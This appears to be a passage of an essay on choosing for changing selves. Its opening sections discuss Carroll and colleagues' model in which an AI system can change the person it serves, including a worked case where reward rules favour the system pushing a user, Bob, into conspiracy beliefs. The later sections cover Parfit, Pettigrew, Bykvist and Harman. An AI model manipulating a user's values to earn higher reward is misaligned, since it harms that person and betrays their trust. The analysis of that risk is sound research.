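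Carroll and colleagues extend this to an AI system whose actions can change the person it serves. Their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* adds a set Θ of cognitive states that the person could be in, and each action can change both the world and the person's cognitive state. It replaces the single reward function with one for each cognitive state θ. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that the person in state θ assigns to taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. The person can therefore value the same move differently in different cognitive states. We could model Marta's case this way, with the manipulator in place of the AI system.

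R_θ is the function that the best available method of learning preferences would produce if applied to the person while she was in state θ. It can therefore include her mistakes as if they were preferences. Under such a method, a bad chess player may appear to be trying to lose, or people who click on misleading headlines may appear to like being misled.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has a single true reward function, and they don't think we could discover it if there were one. We would have to correct everything people say for every bias they have, or question them in a state of mind in which they had no biases. The philosopher Roderick Firth, who proposed judging things as an ideal observer would, thought that such an observer would have to know everything. Better methods may narrow the gap between what people report and what they really want. Until then, anyone who uses reports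 has to deal with apparent changes of value, whether or not the changes are real.

In principle, researchers could learn the whole family by finding many people in each cognitive state and learning one function for each group. But according to the appendix on existing methods, if people only rate what is happening to them at the time, a system never learns how they would rate it from a different cognitive state. Clicks on recommended videos are ratings of this kind. Such ratings could supply the 4 and the 9 in Marta's table but not the −5 or the 1. To learn those, somebody would have to ask her about a life in which she was in a different cognitive state.

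### Normative ambiguity

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total when R_θ scores every step, including steps at which the person is in another state. The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. A policy that all her possible selves rank first is a natural choice, although they might all be mistaken.

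A case can be ambiguous even when the selves agree on some things. In one example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and now thinks that either would be equally good and much better than remaining stuck. After taking up either career, Taylor would think that career was the best choice. The present self, the cook and the teacher all rank remaining stuck last, but they have no shared first choice, so the case is ambiguous.

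The definition considers only states that some policy could bring about. It therefore excludes a wiser Marta, who understood everything about both lives, if no policy could turn Marta into her. Adding her would not remove an ambiguity, because a policy would then have to satisfy one more judge. A theorist who thinks the wiser Marta's opinion should settle the matter has to state that separately.

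### The conspiracy example in numbers

In the conspiracy example, the AI system chooses again at every step. If it shows Bob the material, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. Each Bob values the system's actions like this:

| Standpoint | System does nothing | System influences Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

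(The same numbers also fit a story about a personal trainer, where the influence may seem welcome.)

Suppose the process lasts three steps. If natural Bob scores all three, doing nothing gets 30 and constant influence gets −300. If the conspiracy theorist scores all three, doing nothing gets −300 and constant influence gets 300. Each clearly prefers a different option, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

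One could instead score each step according to the state Bob is in at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this rule *real-time reward*, and it is one of eight objectives they compare. Suppose Bob starts in his natural state. The first step of influence scores −100 because natural Bob objects to it. He is a conspiracy theorist for the next two steps, which score 100 each. The total is 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing. Over two steps, constant influence scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20, so the system should leave him alone. In general, n steps of influence score 100n − 200 and n steps of inaction score 10n. After ten steps, the totals are 800 and 100.

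Natural Bob scores only the first step, however long the process lasts. Someone who likes the real-time rule could reply that he has understated his objection. If he thinks ten steps of this are much worse than three, he should have scored the first step lower than −100. For ten steps, any score below −800 would make inaction the better choice. But the conspiracy theorist could also adjust his numbers, raising his 100 until influence is again the better choice. Carroll and colleagues call this strategic voting between selves and point out that the escalation has no natural end.

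The real-time rule also needs a common scale for the two Bobs. Suppose we divide the conspiracy theorist's numbers by ten, so that he gives −10 to inaction and 10 to influence. He still prefers influence to inaction. But constant influence now scores 10n − 110 in real time, which is less than the 10n for inaction no matter how long the process lasts. So whether the rule favors converting Bob depends on the relative size of the two scales, which we cannot learn from either Bob's preferences.

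The rule can even go against a preference that both of a person's selves share. In another example, the initial self scores inaction 5 and influence 0, and the changed self scores inaction 25 and influence 20, so both prefer that the system do nothing. Over three steps from the initial state, inaction earns 15. But if the system influences the person twice and then stops, it earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the changed self gives both actions higher scores. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect the shared preference.

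That seems right if the changed self merely uses bigger numbers. It is less obvious if the numbers measure how happy she is, since the change would then make her much happier. But in that case, her initial self's rating of 0 for influence leaves out the happier life that influence would lead to. She may have good reasons to reject that happiness, as Marta does, but we can't tell from the model whether she has considered it.

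### Putting the mind into the state of the world

The state in a Markov decision process can contain anything relevant to the decision, including θ. An ordinary reward function could then assign an action one number when Bob is in his natural state and another when he is a conspiracy theorist, so all these labels can seem unnecessary. Computer scientists call a model whose state has several components a *factored* Markov decision process.

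Carroll and colleagues answer this in an appendix. With θ in the state, the reward for a step is R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′), where θ is the person's mind before the step and θ′ is their mind after it. Somebody still has to decide what the reward should be when the two minds disagree. The most obvious choice, using the evaluation of the mind before the step, repeats the real-time rule and disregards θ′ without giving a reason. If the factored model instead leaves the choice open, it settles no more than the model with a family of functions does, and it has no notation for what one self thinks of an action taken when the person is another self.

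Suppose a single function W has to value the happily manipulated life in Marta's table, and its input specifies that she is manipulated in that life. W could return 9, the value she would give the life while manipulated, or −5, the value she gives it now. Both are valid functions of the same augmented state. Including her mind in the state specifies which mind she has in that life, but not which of the two evaluations W should record.

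Carroll and colleagues mentioned a case like Marta's in this argument. The example works well because the real-time rule cannot use her present opinion of the manipulated life. Her cognitive state will have changed by the time she lives it, and the rule scores that life only by her new state.

The state should still include θ, because clear-minded Marta needs to know which mind a life contains before she can object to it. In V_θ(outcome, m), the same state of mind can appear as the subscript or inside the brackets, and we need to be able to vary each while holding the other fixed.

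### Turning changing rewards into a fixed one

Let a *history* be the full record of the world's states, the person's cognitive states and the agent's actions, and let an objective U assign a number to each complete history. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any such objective there is an ordinary Markov decision process, with one fixed reward function, that has exactly the same optimal policies. This result might make the family of functions look unnecessary.

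The proof works by changing what counts as a state:

1. Let each new state contain the entire history up to that point.
2. Set the reward to 0 at every step except the last.
3. At the last step, let the reward be U of the complete history.

The total reward for any history then equals U, so the same policies are best by both measures. Some objectives need less. For the real-time rule, adding the person's current cognitive state to the state of the world is enough.

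With Bob, three different objectives give these totals over three steps:

| Who scores each step | System never influences Bob | System always influences Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his state at the time | 30 | 100 |
| Natural Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −300 | 300 |

We can turn any of these objectives into a fixed-reward problem by giving the total as a single reward at the end. A programmer who has already chosen an objective can therefore pursue it with ordinary methods. The theorem doesn't help the programmer choose, since it applies equally to an objective that protects natural Bob and one that converts him.

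This is a little like Stigler and Becker's treatment of heroin, in which a fixed taste for euphoria explains behaviour that looks like a change of taste. In both cases, one function can be used throughout if the description is rich enough, but that is not evidence that the person's values stayed the same. Bob's new reward function is fixed because somebody fixed U, and Bob may still have gone from hating conspiracy theories to loving them.

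### Preferences about how one's mind changes

The subscript in R_θ represents the judging mind, but the transition being scored, from s to s′ by action a, doesn't include the mind being judged. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A person in their model can express a preference about being influenced only indirectly, by scoring the actions that influence her or the situations they lead to.

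In one of their more far-fetched examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. By Charlie's original reward function, his score rises from −1 a day to 0, since he now drinks the amount he wanted. After the change, he would rate the same day at −5, because he is anxious and still missing his target.

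Charlie would presumably rather not be made anxious, but his original value function cannot represent this, because the state contains only how much he drinks. In the notation that includes an evaluated mind, V_original(two units, calm) could be 0 and V_original(two units, anxious) could be −4. The system's plan would then score worse than leaving him alone, which scores −1. We would not have to give the anxious Charlie any say, because the original Charlie can himself object to being made anxious.

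Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change from one reward function to another. They also note that preferences about influence may be easy to express if the state contains enough information to work out θ. Evaluating the change would take into account how the person came to have the mind m, which V_θ(outcome, m) leaves out. Marta might not object to losing interest in her friends over ten years as their lives drifted apart, but score the same loss at −50 if it happened because a man had manipulated her. To represent this difference, the outcome has to include how the change happened as well as its result.

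Later work has tried to express such preferences directly. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds on the model with changing rewards but separates beliefs from preferences. The state of the world, the person's preferences and her beliefs all change over time, and each can affect the others. The paper also distinguishes the AI system's own actions from the way its designers have arranged for it to present options and ask questions. Because beliefs and preferences are separate, the model can represent lying to Marta and changing what she cares about as different kinds of influence, although an observer would still have to infer her beliefs and preferences from what she says and does.

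The AI system in this model tries to maximise an estimate of the person's true well-being, which includes objective flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. Preferences about how she may change, which Kanwal and Tran call *meta-preferences*, limit the policies it may use. One limit concerns conflict between the layers of her preferences, which range from immediate wants to lasting values. They suggest measuring the conflict at each step and adding it up, with later conflict discounted if appropriate:

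J = D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …

Here D is the amount of conflict at a step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy is acceptable only if J stays within some tolerance. Suppose, with invented figures, that Marta's immediate wants favour an evening at home by 80 to 20 and her values favour seeing friends by 80 to 20. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the proposed measures, gives a conflict of about 0.28 for that evening. Ten such evenings without discounting add up to about 2.8. If the man weakens her values until they match her wants, the conflict falls to 0, which makes a limit on inner conflict easier to meet.

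A second limit concerns whether the person endorses what has happened. Kanwal and Tran use her preferences at the end, θ_T, to measure how dissatisfied she would be with the whole course of events compared with some readily available alternative. The happily manipulated Marta would not be dissatisfied at all, so this limit allows her manipulated life. Kanwal and Tran do not rely on these two limits alone, because they also want AI systems to avoid manipulating people and distorting their beliefs. But the second limit still depends on which preferences are used. If it used her preferences at the start, θ₀, it could rule out the manipulated life.

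## Present values, later values and mixtures of both

Judging everything by Marta's initial preferences would protect her from the manipulator, but the same rule can seem too rigid for milder changes. Pettigrew spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He disliked some of what he expected from parenthood, such as less time for his friends. But he had watched some of those friends become parents and come to value time with a child more than time with him. He thought he might change in the same way, and that his new values would suit a parent's life better than his present ones.

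Suppose Tom is deciding whether to adopt a child or stay childless. The figures here are invented, and we assume that his present and later ratings share one scale. Tom now rates a childless life 6 and adoption 2. If he stays childless, he will later rate his life 7, and if he adopts, he will later rate it 9.

| Who is judging | Childless life | Life with an adopted child |
|---|---|---|
| Tom now | 6 | 2 |
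| Tom later, in the life he chose | 7 | 9 |

### Going by what one wants now

The *present-aim theory*, which Parfit discusses in *Reasons and Persons*, holds that a person has most reason to do whatever would best achieve his present aims. The simplest version uses the desires he happens to have, so under it Tom compares 6 with 2 and stays childless. Another version uses the desires he would have if he knew the facts and thought clearly. A third, the critical version, adds that some desires are irrational in themselves and that reason may require others.

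Parfit defends the theory mainly by attacking its rival, the self-interest theory, on which each person should aim at whatever is best for himself over his whole life. Under that theory, Tom may favour himself over strangers but not his present aims over his later ones. Parfit asks why reasons should depend on who somebody is but never on when he is acting. If a pain can matter less to Tom because it will be a stranger's, perhaps an aim can matter less to him because he won't have it for another ten years. Anyone who wants Tom to be impartial between times has to explain why he needn't also be impartial between people.

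Under the present-aim theory, Tom can still have reason to consider the pleasures of fatherhood, because if he cares now about being happy at sixty, that is one of his present aims. The harder case is someone who doesn't care now about what will happen to him later. Parfit imagines a man who is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on future Tuesdays, and who would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over slight pain on a Wednesday. Under the first two versions of the theory, his attitude isn't irrational if it survives reflection. Under the critical version it can be, but defenders of that version then have to say which of a person's later concerns he must care about now, which is the same question Tom faces.

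### Treating every time of life alike

Thomas Nagel defended the opposite view in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He argued that someone who will need Italian next year has a reason to study it now, whether or not he wants to. According to Nagel, the present is only one time in a person's life, and the person is equally real at all of them. If he will have a reason to want something later, he already has a reason to prepare for it.

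This works well for tastes. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the rides now, but that is no reason to buy the trip if he won't enjoy them by then. Pettigrew's brother, who loathed broccoli, once joked that he didn't want to learn to like it because then he would end up eating it. The remark is funny because he objected only to the taste, which he would by then enjoy.

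Neutrality between times is harder to apply to values than to preferences. In the case of risk and security described earlier, Nagel allowed that a man who thinks his later values worthless may disregard them now. So neutrality applies to Tom only if he regards his reluctance as a preference rather than a judgement that parents waste their lives.

Even then it is unclear what neutrality requires. If we count one Tom now and one Tom later, the averages are 6.5 for childlessness and 5.5 for adoption, so he should stay childless. But if Tom adopts, he will be a father for decades. If we count each year of his life as a self, with one present year and thirty later ones, the averages are about 7.0 and 8.8, and he should adopt. The second calculation seems closer to Nagel's reasoning, and it gives Tom's present view almost no weight.

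Pettigrew raises a related difficulty, which he calls the Stoic objection. Research by Anat Bardi and colleagues suggests that police training changes recruits' values to fit the job. Someone who gave all her selves equal weight would often have to choose the career that would do most to make her like it.

### Asking each later self about its own life

Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) concerns a man who will wish he were single if he marries and will wish he were married if he doesn't. Suppose that as a husband he would rate marriage 5 and single life 7, while as a bachelor he would rate single life 3 and marriage 8. Bykvist proposes that a prudent choice should take into account only how each possible self would rate the life he would be leading. The husband rates his own life 5 and the bachelor rates his 3, so the man should marry. Bykvist leaves out the 7 and the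 8 because he thinks that how someone would have felt about a life he never led has no bearing on how well that life would go for him.

In *Can Unstable Preferences Provide a Stable Standard of Well-Being?* (2010), Bykvist explains that using the full rankings leaves the man with no stable standard to aim at. If one life is better for a person than another whenever he prefers it, then single life is better for the man if he marries, and marriage is better for him if he stays single. Comparing 5 with 3 avoids this, but it has the odd consequence that marriage is better for a man who, once married, would rank it below single life. Pettigrew's character Cheragh is in a similar position. If she writes her novel, her literary standards will rise above it and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and regret not writing a book that would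 have met them.

Under Bykvist's rule, Tom compares 9 with 7 and adopts, and his present opinion doesn't count. Without a further restriction, the rule also supports the outcome the manipulator wants for Marta, as did judging each life by the mind she would have in it. Pettigrew objects that such rules give too little weight to what a person values now, an objection close to Rawls's complaint about "bare persons".

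It also matters whether the later selves judge moments or whole lives. Pettigrew imagines Chinara, who wants very much to have written a novel, cares little for the process of writing, and will stop caring about the achievement once the book is finished. She never gets what she wants at the time she wants it, so under a rule that scores each moment by her desires at that moment, she should not start. But she would hardly be irrational to spend years working towards something she wanted the whole time.

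### Choices that replace their own basis

Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that we can judge whether such choices are rational. In *Big Decisions* (2006) she considered choices that transform a person's core beliefs and desires, that he makes knowingly and can't undo, and that leave him thinking about the life he turned down. One of her examples is a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they became parents. He had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy.

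We normally judge a choice by the beliefs and desires of the person who makes it. This man had one set before his choice and another after, and each may have been consistent. Ullmann-Margalit questioned whether anything could make the choice rational when his outlooks before and after it were so different. She didn't deny that he could choose, or that he could be pleased with his choice later.

Her doubt is reasonable where the two outlooks conflict, but parenthood seldom replaces everything a person cares about. If a man hates the thought of neglecting a child now and would still hate it as a father, and he knows that he would neglect his own, he has a reason to refuse fatherhood under both outlooks.

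Pettigrew reads Ullmann-Margalit as coming close to a different proposal, that such a person should consult his preferences about which preferences to have. Pettigrew rejects this as a general solution, partly because these higher-order preferences may change too, as they did for the boring father, who had not wanted a parent's tastes and then approved of having them. Like Watson, Pettigrew also sees no reason why the higher-order preference should take priority, since someone who wishes he liked Handel more than television talent shows could give up the wish instead.

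Someone who believes in objective value can find a common basis in another way. If a person's utilities only express her beliefs about what is really worthwhile, a change in them is a change of opinion. Pettigrew illustrates this with Effie, who is 20 and thinks it equally likely that an army career is worth 9 or 1, so she now values it at 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5. By thirty she will be 90 per cent confident either that it is worth 9 or that it is worth 1, and will value it at 8.2 or 1.8 accordingly. She now thinks these equally likely, and their average is also 5, so it makes no difference whether she uses her present values or her expectation of her later ones. Pettigrew thinks the view behind this solution is implausibly strong, since it requires a single correct set of values for everybody.

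### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew suggests that Tom should think of himself as a group whose members are his past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding on behalf of them all. Each self has *local* utilities, which measure how much that self values an outcome. Tom should decide by his *global* utilities, which are weighted sums of the local ones. The value of an option *a* is

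V(a) = Σ P_a(s) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)].

The sum runs over the possible states of the world. P_a(s) is how likely Tom now thinks state s is, supposing he chooses *a*, and each U is the value that one of his selves in that state gives to it. The weights α lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The later father's values therefore count in evaluating the life with the child but not the childless life, in which he doesn't exist.

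If present Tom has weight w and later Tom has the rest, the two options score

childless life: 6w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − w

adoption: 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w.

Adoption is the better choice only if w, the weight on Tom's present values, is below 1/3. At w = 1 he follows the simplest present-aim theory, and at w = 0 he follows Bykvist's rule. In Pettigrew's own example, Aneri values police work at 3 now and would value it at 10 as an officer, while she values the conservation job at 5 throughout. She should join the police if the weight on her present values is below 5/7, which includes the case where they count twice as much as her later ones (a weight of 2/3).

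The formula uses only Tom's present beliefs. Pettigrew's reason is that all of Tom's selves want his beliefs to be accurate, so none can complain if he uses his best current estimate. His other selves could complain if he used only his current values, because they don't share them. Suppose Tom thinks he has an 80 per cent chance of being a glad father who rates his life 9, and a 20 per cent chance of regretting adoption and rating it 1. The later value of adoption is then 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4, and adoption scores higher only if w is below 1/11.

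Paul replies that Tom has no proper way to get these numbers. Her argument from ignorance applies to the 9, and she thinks that if he takes that number from other parents, he is no longer choosing authentically. She also doubts that he could imagine the father well enough to put the two of them on one scale. Pettigrew admits that he isn't sure he could judge whether losing his job now would be worse than seeing his child lose theirs later. But he thinks there are other ways to find a common scale, and that Tom can handle the rest of his ignorance with probabilities.

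The answer can depend on how specifically Tom describes the outcomes. Describing an outcome as "having a shy child" rather than "having a child" may change the sum. To fix this, Pettigrew proposes specifying everything that any of the selves would ever care about, which Tom could do only very roughly.

### Setting the weights

Tom's decision depends on whether w is above or below 1/3, but Pettigrew thinks rationality imposes almost no constraints on the weights. The constraints he does accept are closer to moral ones. In a later essay, he says that Tom must give his future selves some weight because his decision will affect them, and that Tom may perhaps give his present self a bit more, though he doesn't say how much.

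Parfit thought it reasonable to care more about the selves to whom one is more closely connected by memories, beliefs and character. If Tom follows this advice, he gives less weight to his future self as a father the more fatherhood would change him. Parfit's view also helps Marta. By the earlier figures, and assuming that she would still give her clear-minded life a score of 4, the manipulated life scores 9 − 14w, which is higher than 4 if w is below 5/14, or about 0.36. The manipulated Marta would share few of her present values, so she has a reason to keep w well above that. But if she chose 0.3, she could let the man take over without breaking any rule of Pettigrew's theory.

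Past selves can also have a claim on what a person decides. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide partly by what one wanted ten years ago. Parfit and James Griffin offered the counterexample of a lifelong atheist, proud of facing death without religion, who panics on his deathbed and wants a priest. If his past values count for nothing, he should send for one. Pettigrew doubts that the example works, because the man may still hold his old values and be giving in to temptation. He prefers the case of Blandine, who gave up time with her friends to practise music and to study, so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics. Her place at university depends on those years of work. Pettigrew compares her with a woman whose grandmother made sacrifices for her education and hoped she would go to university.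 If the granddaughter should give her grandmother's wishes some weight, he argues, Blandine should do the same for the wishes of her earlier selves. Brandt's supporters could answer that Blandine changed her mind and the grandmother never did. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's earlier selves never did either, since each of them wanted music for as long as she existed. This reply will persuade only people who already think of a person as a series of selves.

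Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory gives less practical guidance than it promises. She uses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign now, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. The weighted sum can support either choice, depending on the weights. If he favours the self to whom he is most closely connected, he should sign. But Burri also imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should reserve the money for portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give Fernanda's later values more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, but anyone who uses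 it that way has to decide which values are better before calculating the sum. Burri doubts that any other work in decision theory could do much better.

### Weights that shift as time passes

If a person always favours his present self, the weight he gives each self changes as he gets older. Suppose Fernando values charity at 8 and portraits at 4 now, and will value charity at 3 and portraits at 9 when he retires. He puts 0.7 of the weight on whichever self is present and 0.3 on the other.

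| When he decides | Charity | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| In retirement | 4.5 | 7.5 |

Like Marta with her locked savings, he could end up paying one fee to commit the money and another to release it.

This can happen even if his tastes never change. Arif Ahmed pointed out that connectedness falls quickly at first, as short-term memories fade, and then levels off. A person who weights his selves by connectedness may prefer one block of chocolate today to two tomorrow, but also prefer two blocks in a year and a day to one in a year. When the year is up, he will want the single block.

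Ahmed concluded that such weights are irrational. Pettigrew accepts that they leave people open to exploitation but denies that this makes them irrational. A steady preference for charity would save Fernando the two fees but leave him worse off by the values he will have in retirement, while a steady preference for portraits would be worse by the values he has now. To show that he has made a mistake, a critic would need a standpoint from which one steady preference is better, and the argument about wasted fees doesn't provide one.

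Fernando could avoid the reversals by fixing each self's weight for life. Pettigrew thinks the only principled fixed weights are equal ones, and that having to use them would make a person feel alienated from his own decisions, because selves he has little in common with would count as much as his present self. Pettigrew's defence of changing weights seems right as far as rationality goes, but it won't help Fernando make a plan he can expect to keep. Tom's problem is milder, since he can't undo an adoption whatever his later weights are.

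### What the numbers already include

The philosopher Sarah Moss suggested to Pettigrew that no mixing is necessary, because Tom's present utilities can cover everything he values now, including how much he wants to consider his later self. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, notes that Yoaav Isaacs has argued for something similar.

The objection succeeds if a utility is only a summary of a person's overall preferences, as *constructivists* believe. Pettigrew is a *realist*, who holds that utilities measure the strength of actual desires, and Tom clearly has some desires that fatherhood would change. Randell reports that Paul also worries about the constructivist answer, because if Tom doesn't know enough about fatherhood to give it a value, an overall preference about it would be just as uninformed.

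Under Pettigrew's answer, Tom must still avoid double counting. Suppose he first gave adoption 0, then raised it to 2 because he expected to be a glad father. If he now adds in the father's 9, he counts that gladness twice. If he uses the original 0 instead, adoption wins only if w is below 1/4. Marta's problem is worse. Her −5 already takes into account how content she would be, so mixing in the later 9 partly overrules her considered view. She could work out a narrower utility that ignores her later self's opinions, but it might leave out her objection to having those opinions.

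Pettigrew measures how much a person values an outcome by the gambles she would exchange for the certainty of getting it. Randell argues that this method leaves out the value of risk itself, which matters in many choices that could change who a person is. A mountaineer would not value reaching the summit in the same way if she had known that nothing could go wrong. A new teacher in a school full of jaded colleagues risks becoming jaded too, and her pride in staying committed depends on that risk having been real. Asking what she would give up to be certain of staying committed measures the value of a different experience, one without the risk.

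One could describe the outcome as "staying committed in spite of a real risk". Randell replies that this still guarantees the result, so there is no real risk. That seems too quick, since a climber safely home knows how things turned out and can still value having been in danger. But nobody could guarantee her that outcome in advance, so Randell is right that the usual gambles can't measure its value. The risk may also count against a choice, as Randell accepts. Tom might hate gambling with his own character even if he felt sure he would like the result, and neither the 2 nor the 9 need reflect this.

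### Selves that exaggerate

With a weighted sum, a self can gain influence by reporting more extreme numbers. With equal weights, Tom's childless life leads adoption by 6.5 to 5.5. If the later father claimed 12 for his life instead of 9, adoption would score 7 and win. Present Tom could respond by cutting his figure for adoption from 2 to 0, which would lower adoption's score to 6. The father could then claim 14. Whoever revises last wins, because a self with any weight can overcome a lead by changing its number by more than the lead divided by its weight. The two Bobs could also keep revising their numbers against each other without end.

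Pettigrew could say that this is lying, since on his view the strength of a desire is a fact that nobody is free to revise. Tom's later selves aren't present to lie anyway. Tom fills in both rows of the table himself, so he might skew the figures towards the answer he wants.

The problem remains even when reports are honest, because some changes produce extreme desires, and a rule that adds up strengths of desire favours those changes. Suppose that joining a sect would make Tom a fanatic who values life in the sect at 1,000. He now values that life at −100, and he gives his present self nine-tenths of the weight. The sect scores 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 1,000 = 10, which is higher than any other option in his table.

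We could prevent this by scoring every self's preferences on the same range, with 1 for its favourite option and 0 for its least favourite. But if Tom would still prefer childlessness after staying childless, that life scores 1, while adoption scores 1 − w. Adoption therefore loses whenever his present self has any weight, even if he is only slightly reluctant now and would love the child deeply. The shared range limits the fanatical convert's influence only by ignoring how much any self cares. To count the father's enthusiasm but discount the convert's, Tom would have to consider how each of them came to feel it.

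## Approval given after the change

Tom could set weights aside and ask the simpler question of whether he will be glad he adopted a child if he does. He expects that he will, so perhaps he should adopt. People often reason like this, and it often works. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to the cinema. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day that she had, and concluded that she should.

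The same reasoning can fail. A drug might lead someone to make terrible choices while keeping her delighted with them and with the drug. An explorer might know in advance that an expedition would give her misleading evidence of an important discovery, and that she would come home wrongly thinking the trip had been worth the expense. Both women can predict that they will be glad, but neither has a reason to go ahead. Harman sets such cases aside because the gladness would be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence. She is more interested in cases where it would be perfectly reasonable.

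### The teenage mother and the deaf child

A fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby. She knows that motherhood would be easier when she is older, and that a child now would make it much harder to get a good education. But she knows that if she has the child, she will love him and will not wish she had waited. Harman thinks the girl would be right to feel that way later, but that she should still wait.

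The girl could use the same argument to reach the opposite conclusion. If she waits until her twenties, she will have a different son, Tommy, and will be glad that she waited, because otherwise he would not exist. Harman argues that being glad either way doesn't make both choices reasonable, because an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see that her life would go much better if she waited. Comparing how glad she would be in each case doesn't help either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is only just managing, and whose whole family would be considerably worse off with a fifth child. She would be passionately glad of the child once she had it, but only mildly glad to have been prudent if she decided against it.

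Harman argues that what people can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love. As a mother, the girl would love a particular boy, and she could reasonably prefer a world with him in it even if she admitted that things would have gone better otherwise. At fourteen she has no son to love, so she does not yet have that reason. Her choice would create the attachment that later made her gladness reasonable.

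Harman's other main case concerns the parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, who can give him a cochlear implant that would let him understand speech and learn to talk. They know deaf adults whose friendships, interests and characters have grown out of their deafness, and who do not wish they had been cured. If Stevie's parents refuse the implant, they will come to love the man he becomes and will not wish he had turned out differently. Harman thinks this attitude would be reasonable too. But they do not yet love him as that man, so their future love gives them no reason to refuse the implant now.

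Some deaf people argue against cochlear implants for babies on similar grounds. They are glad that nobody cured them, think everyone else should be glad of it too, and infer that nobody should cure a deaf baby. Harman answers that one can value a deaf person as he is and still choose hearing for a child whom deafness has not yet shaped. She believes that being deaf is worse than hearing, which she admits is controversial, but to reject the inference she needs only the weaker claim that a deaf baby's parents are not obliged to prefer leaving him deaf. She needs the controversial claim for a bolder conclusion, that someone can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way that person ought to care about. The teenage mother's case cannot establish this conclusion, because waiting to have a child would not have been better for the son she had.

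### When later gladness is evidence

If Harman works on her paper, things will go better in all the ways she should care about. That is why she should work, and it is also why she will be glad. Her gladness is a sign that she should work, but it isn't what makes this true. She thinks most everyday cases are like this, so someone who expects to be glad of a choice usually has some reason to think she should make it. She loses that reason if she knows that any of these things is true of her gladness:

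- it would be unreasonable;
- it would come from misleading evidence;
- it would come from love for someone;
- it would come from being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have been.

Someone who likes her own laziness and her habit of challenging authority considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She knows that the army would make her tougher and more respectful, and that she would come to value these traits. Harman denies that this is a good reason to join, a verdict many people will resist. By becoming tougher, she may find out that toughness is worth having, and her later approval would then be evidence in favor of joining. But it may be hard to tell in advance whether she would have learned something or merely stopped appreciating the traits she had before.

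The gladness Tom can expect to feel as a father would come from love for a particular child, so on Harman's account it is not evidence that he should adopt. His friends' enthusiasm for parenthood is doubtful evidence for a similar reason. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses to the value of parenthood because they will think about how glad they are that their children exist. Tom might learn more by asking his friends how well they sleep and how often they see their own friends.

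Tom can still give the later father's values some weight. Under Pettigrew's weighted sum, they count because the father is one of Tom's selves, not because he is a better judge. Harman contrasts her view with the theory that a person's good consists in satisfied desires. On that theory, the satisfaction he will get later can itself make a choice right. Her argument doesn't refute that theory, but it does weaken the idea that the father must know best because he has tried both lives.

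### Deferring to a later self

Philosophers have discussed the same kind of deference for beliefs. In *Belief and the Will* (1984), Bas van Fraassen proposed the *reflection principle*:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r.

A person's current probability for a claim, given that she will later assign it a probability of r, should be r. For example, a woman might expect tomorrow's forecast to leave her either 80 or 20 per cent confident that it will rain on Saturday. If she thinks the two outcomes equally likely, she should be 50 per cent confident today.

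David Christensen's *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991) gives the counterexample of a drug that makes people extremely confident that they can fly. Suppose a man knows that he has taken it and will soon be 99 per cent sure that he can fly. Under the principle, he should be 99 per cent sure already, which is absurd.

He is, admittedly, open to the kind of guaranteed loss that van Fraassen used to defend the principle. Before the drug works, he will accept £1 for promising to pay £100 if he can fly. After the drug has convinced him that he can fly, he will pay £99 for someone else's promise of £100 if he can fly. The two promises cancel out, so he loses £98 whether or not he can fly. But he cannot put this right by believing now that he can fly, and he would do better to have a friend hold his money while the drug is working.

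The woman can defer to tomorrow's opinion because she will have read the forecast and will still be thinking clearly. The man cannot defer to his later opinion, because he will have learned nothing about flying and the drug will have damaged his judgement. Harman's principle is therefore that a person should adopt a belief she expects to hold later if she has good reason to expect that she will hold it reasonably and be in no worse a position to judge the evidence.

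Under Harman's parallel principle for desires, *Reflection for Desires*, a person should prefer now whatever she reasonably expects to prefer reasonably later, provided she will be no worse placed to know the facts or to evaluate them. The fourteen-year-old is a counterexample once she has decided to conceive, since she can then foresee that she will reasonably prefer having done so. Before she decides, she cannot predict which preference she will have. Harman thinks the principle may hold for beliefs and fail for desires because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about Saturday's weather is the same for everyone. But what a person can reasonably want may change when she comes to love someone.

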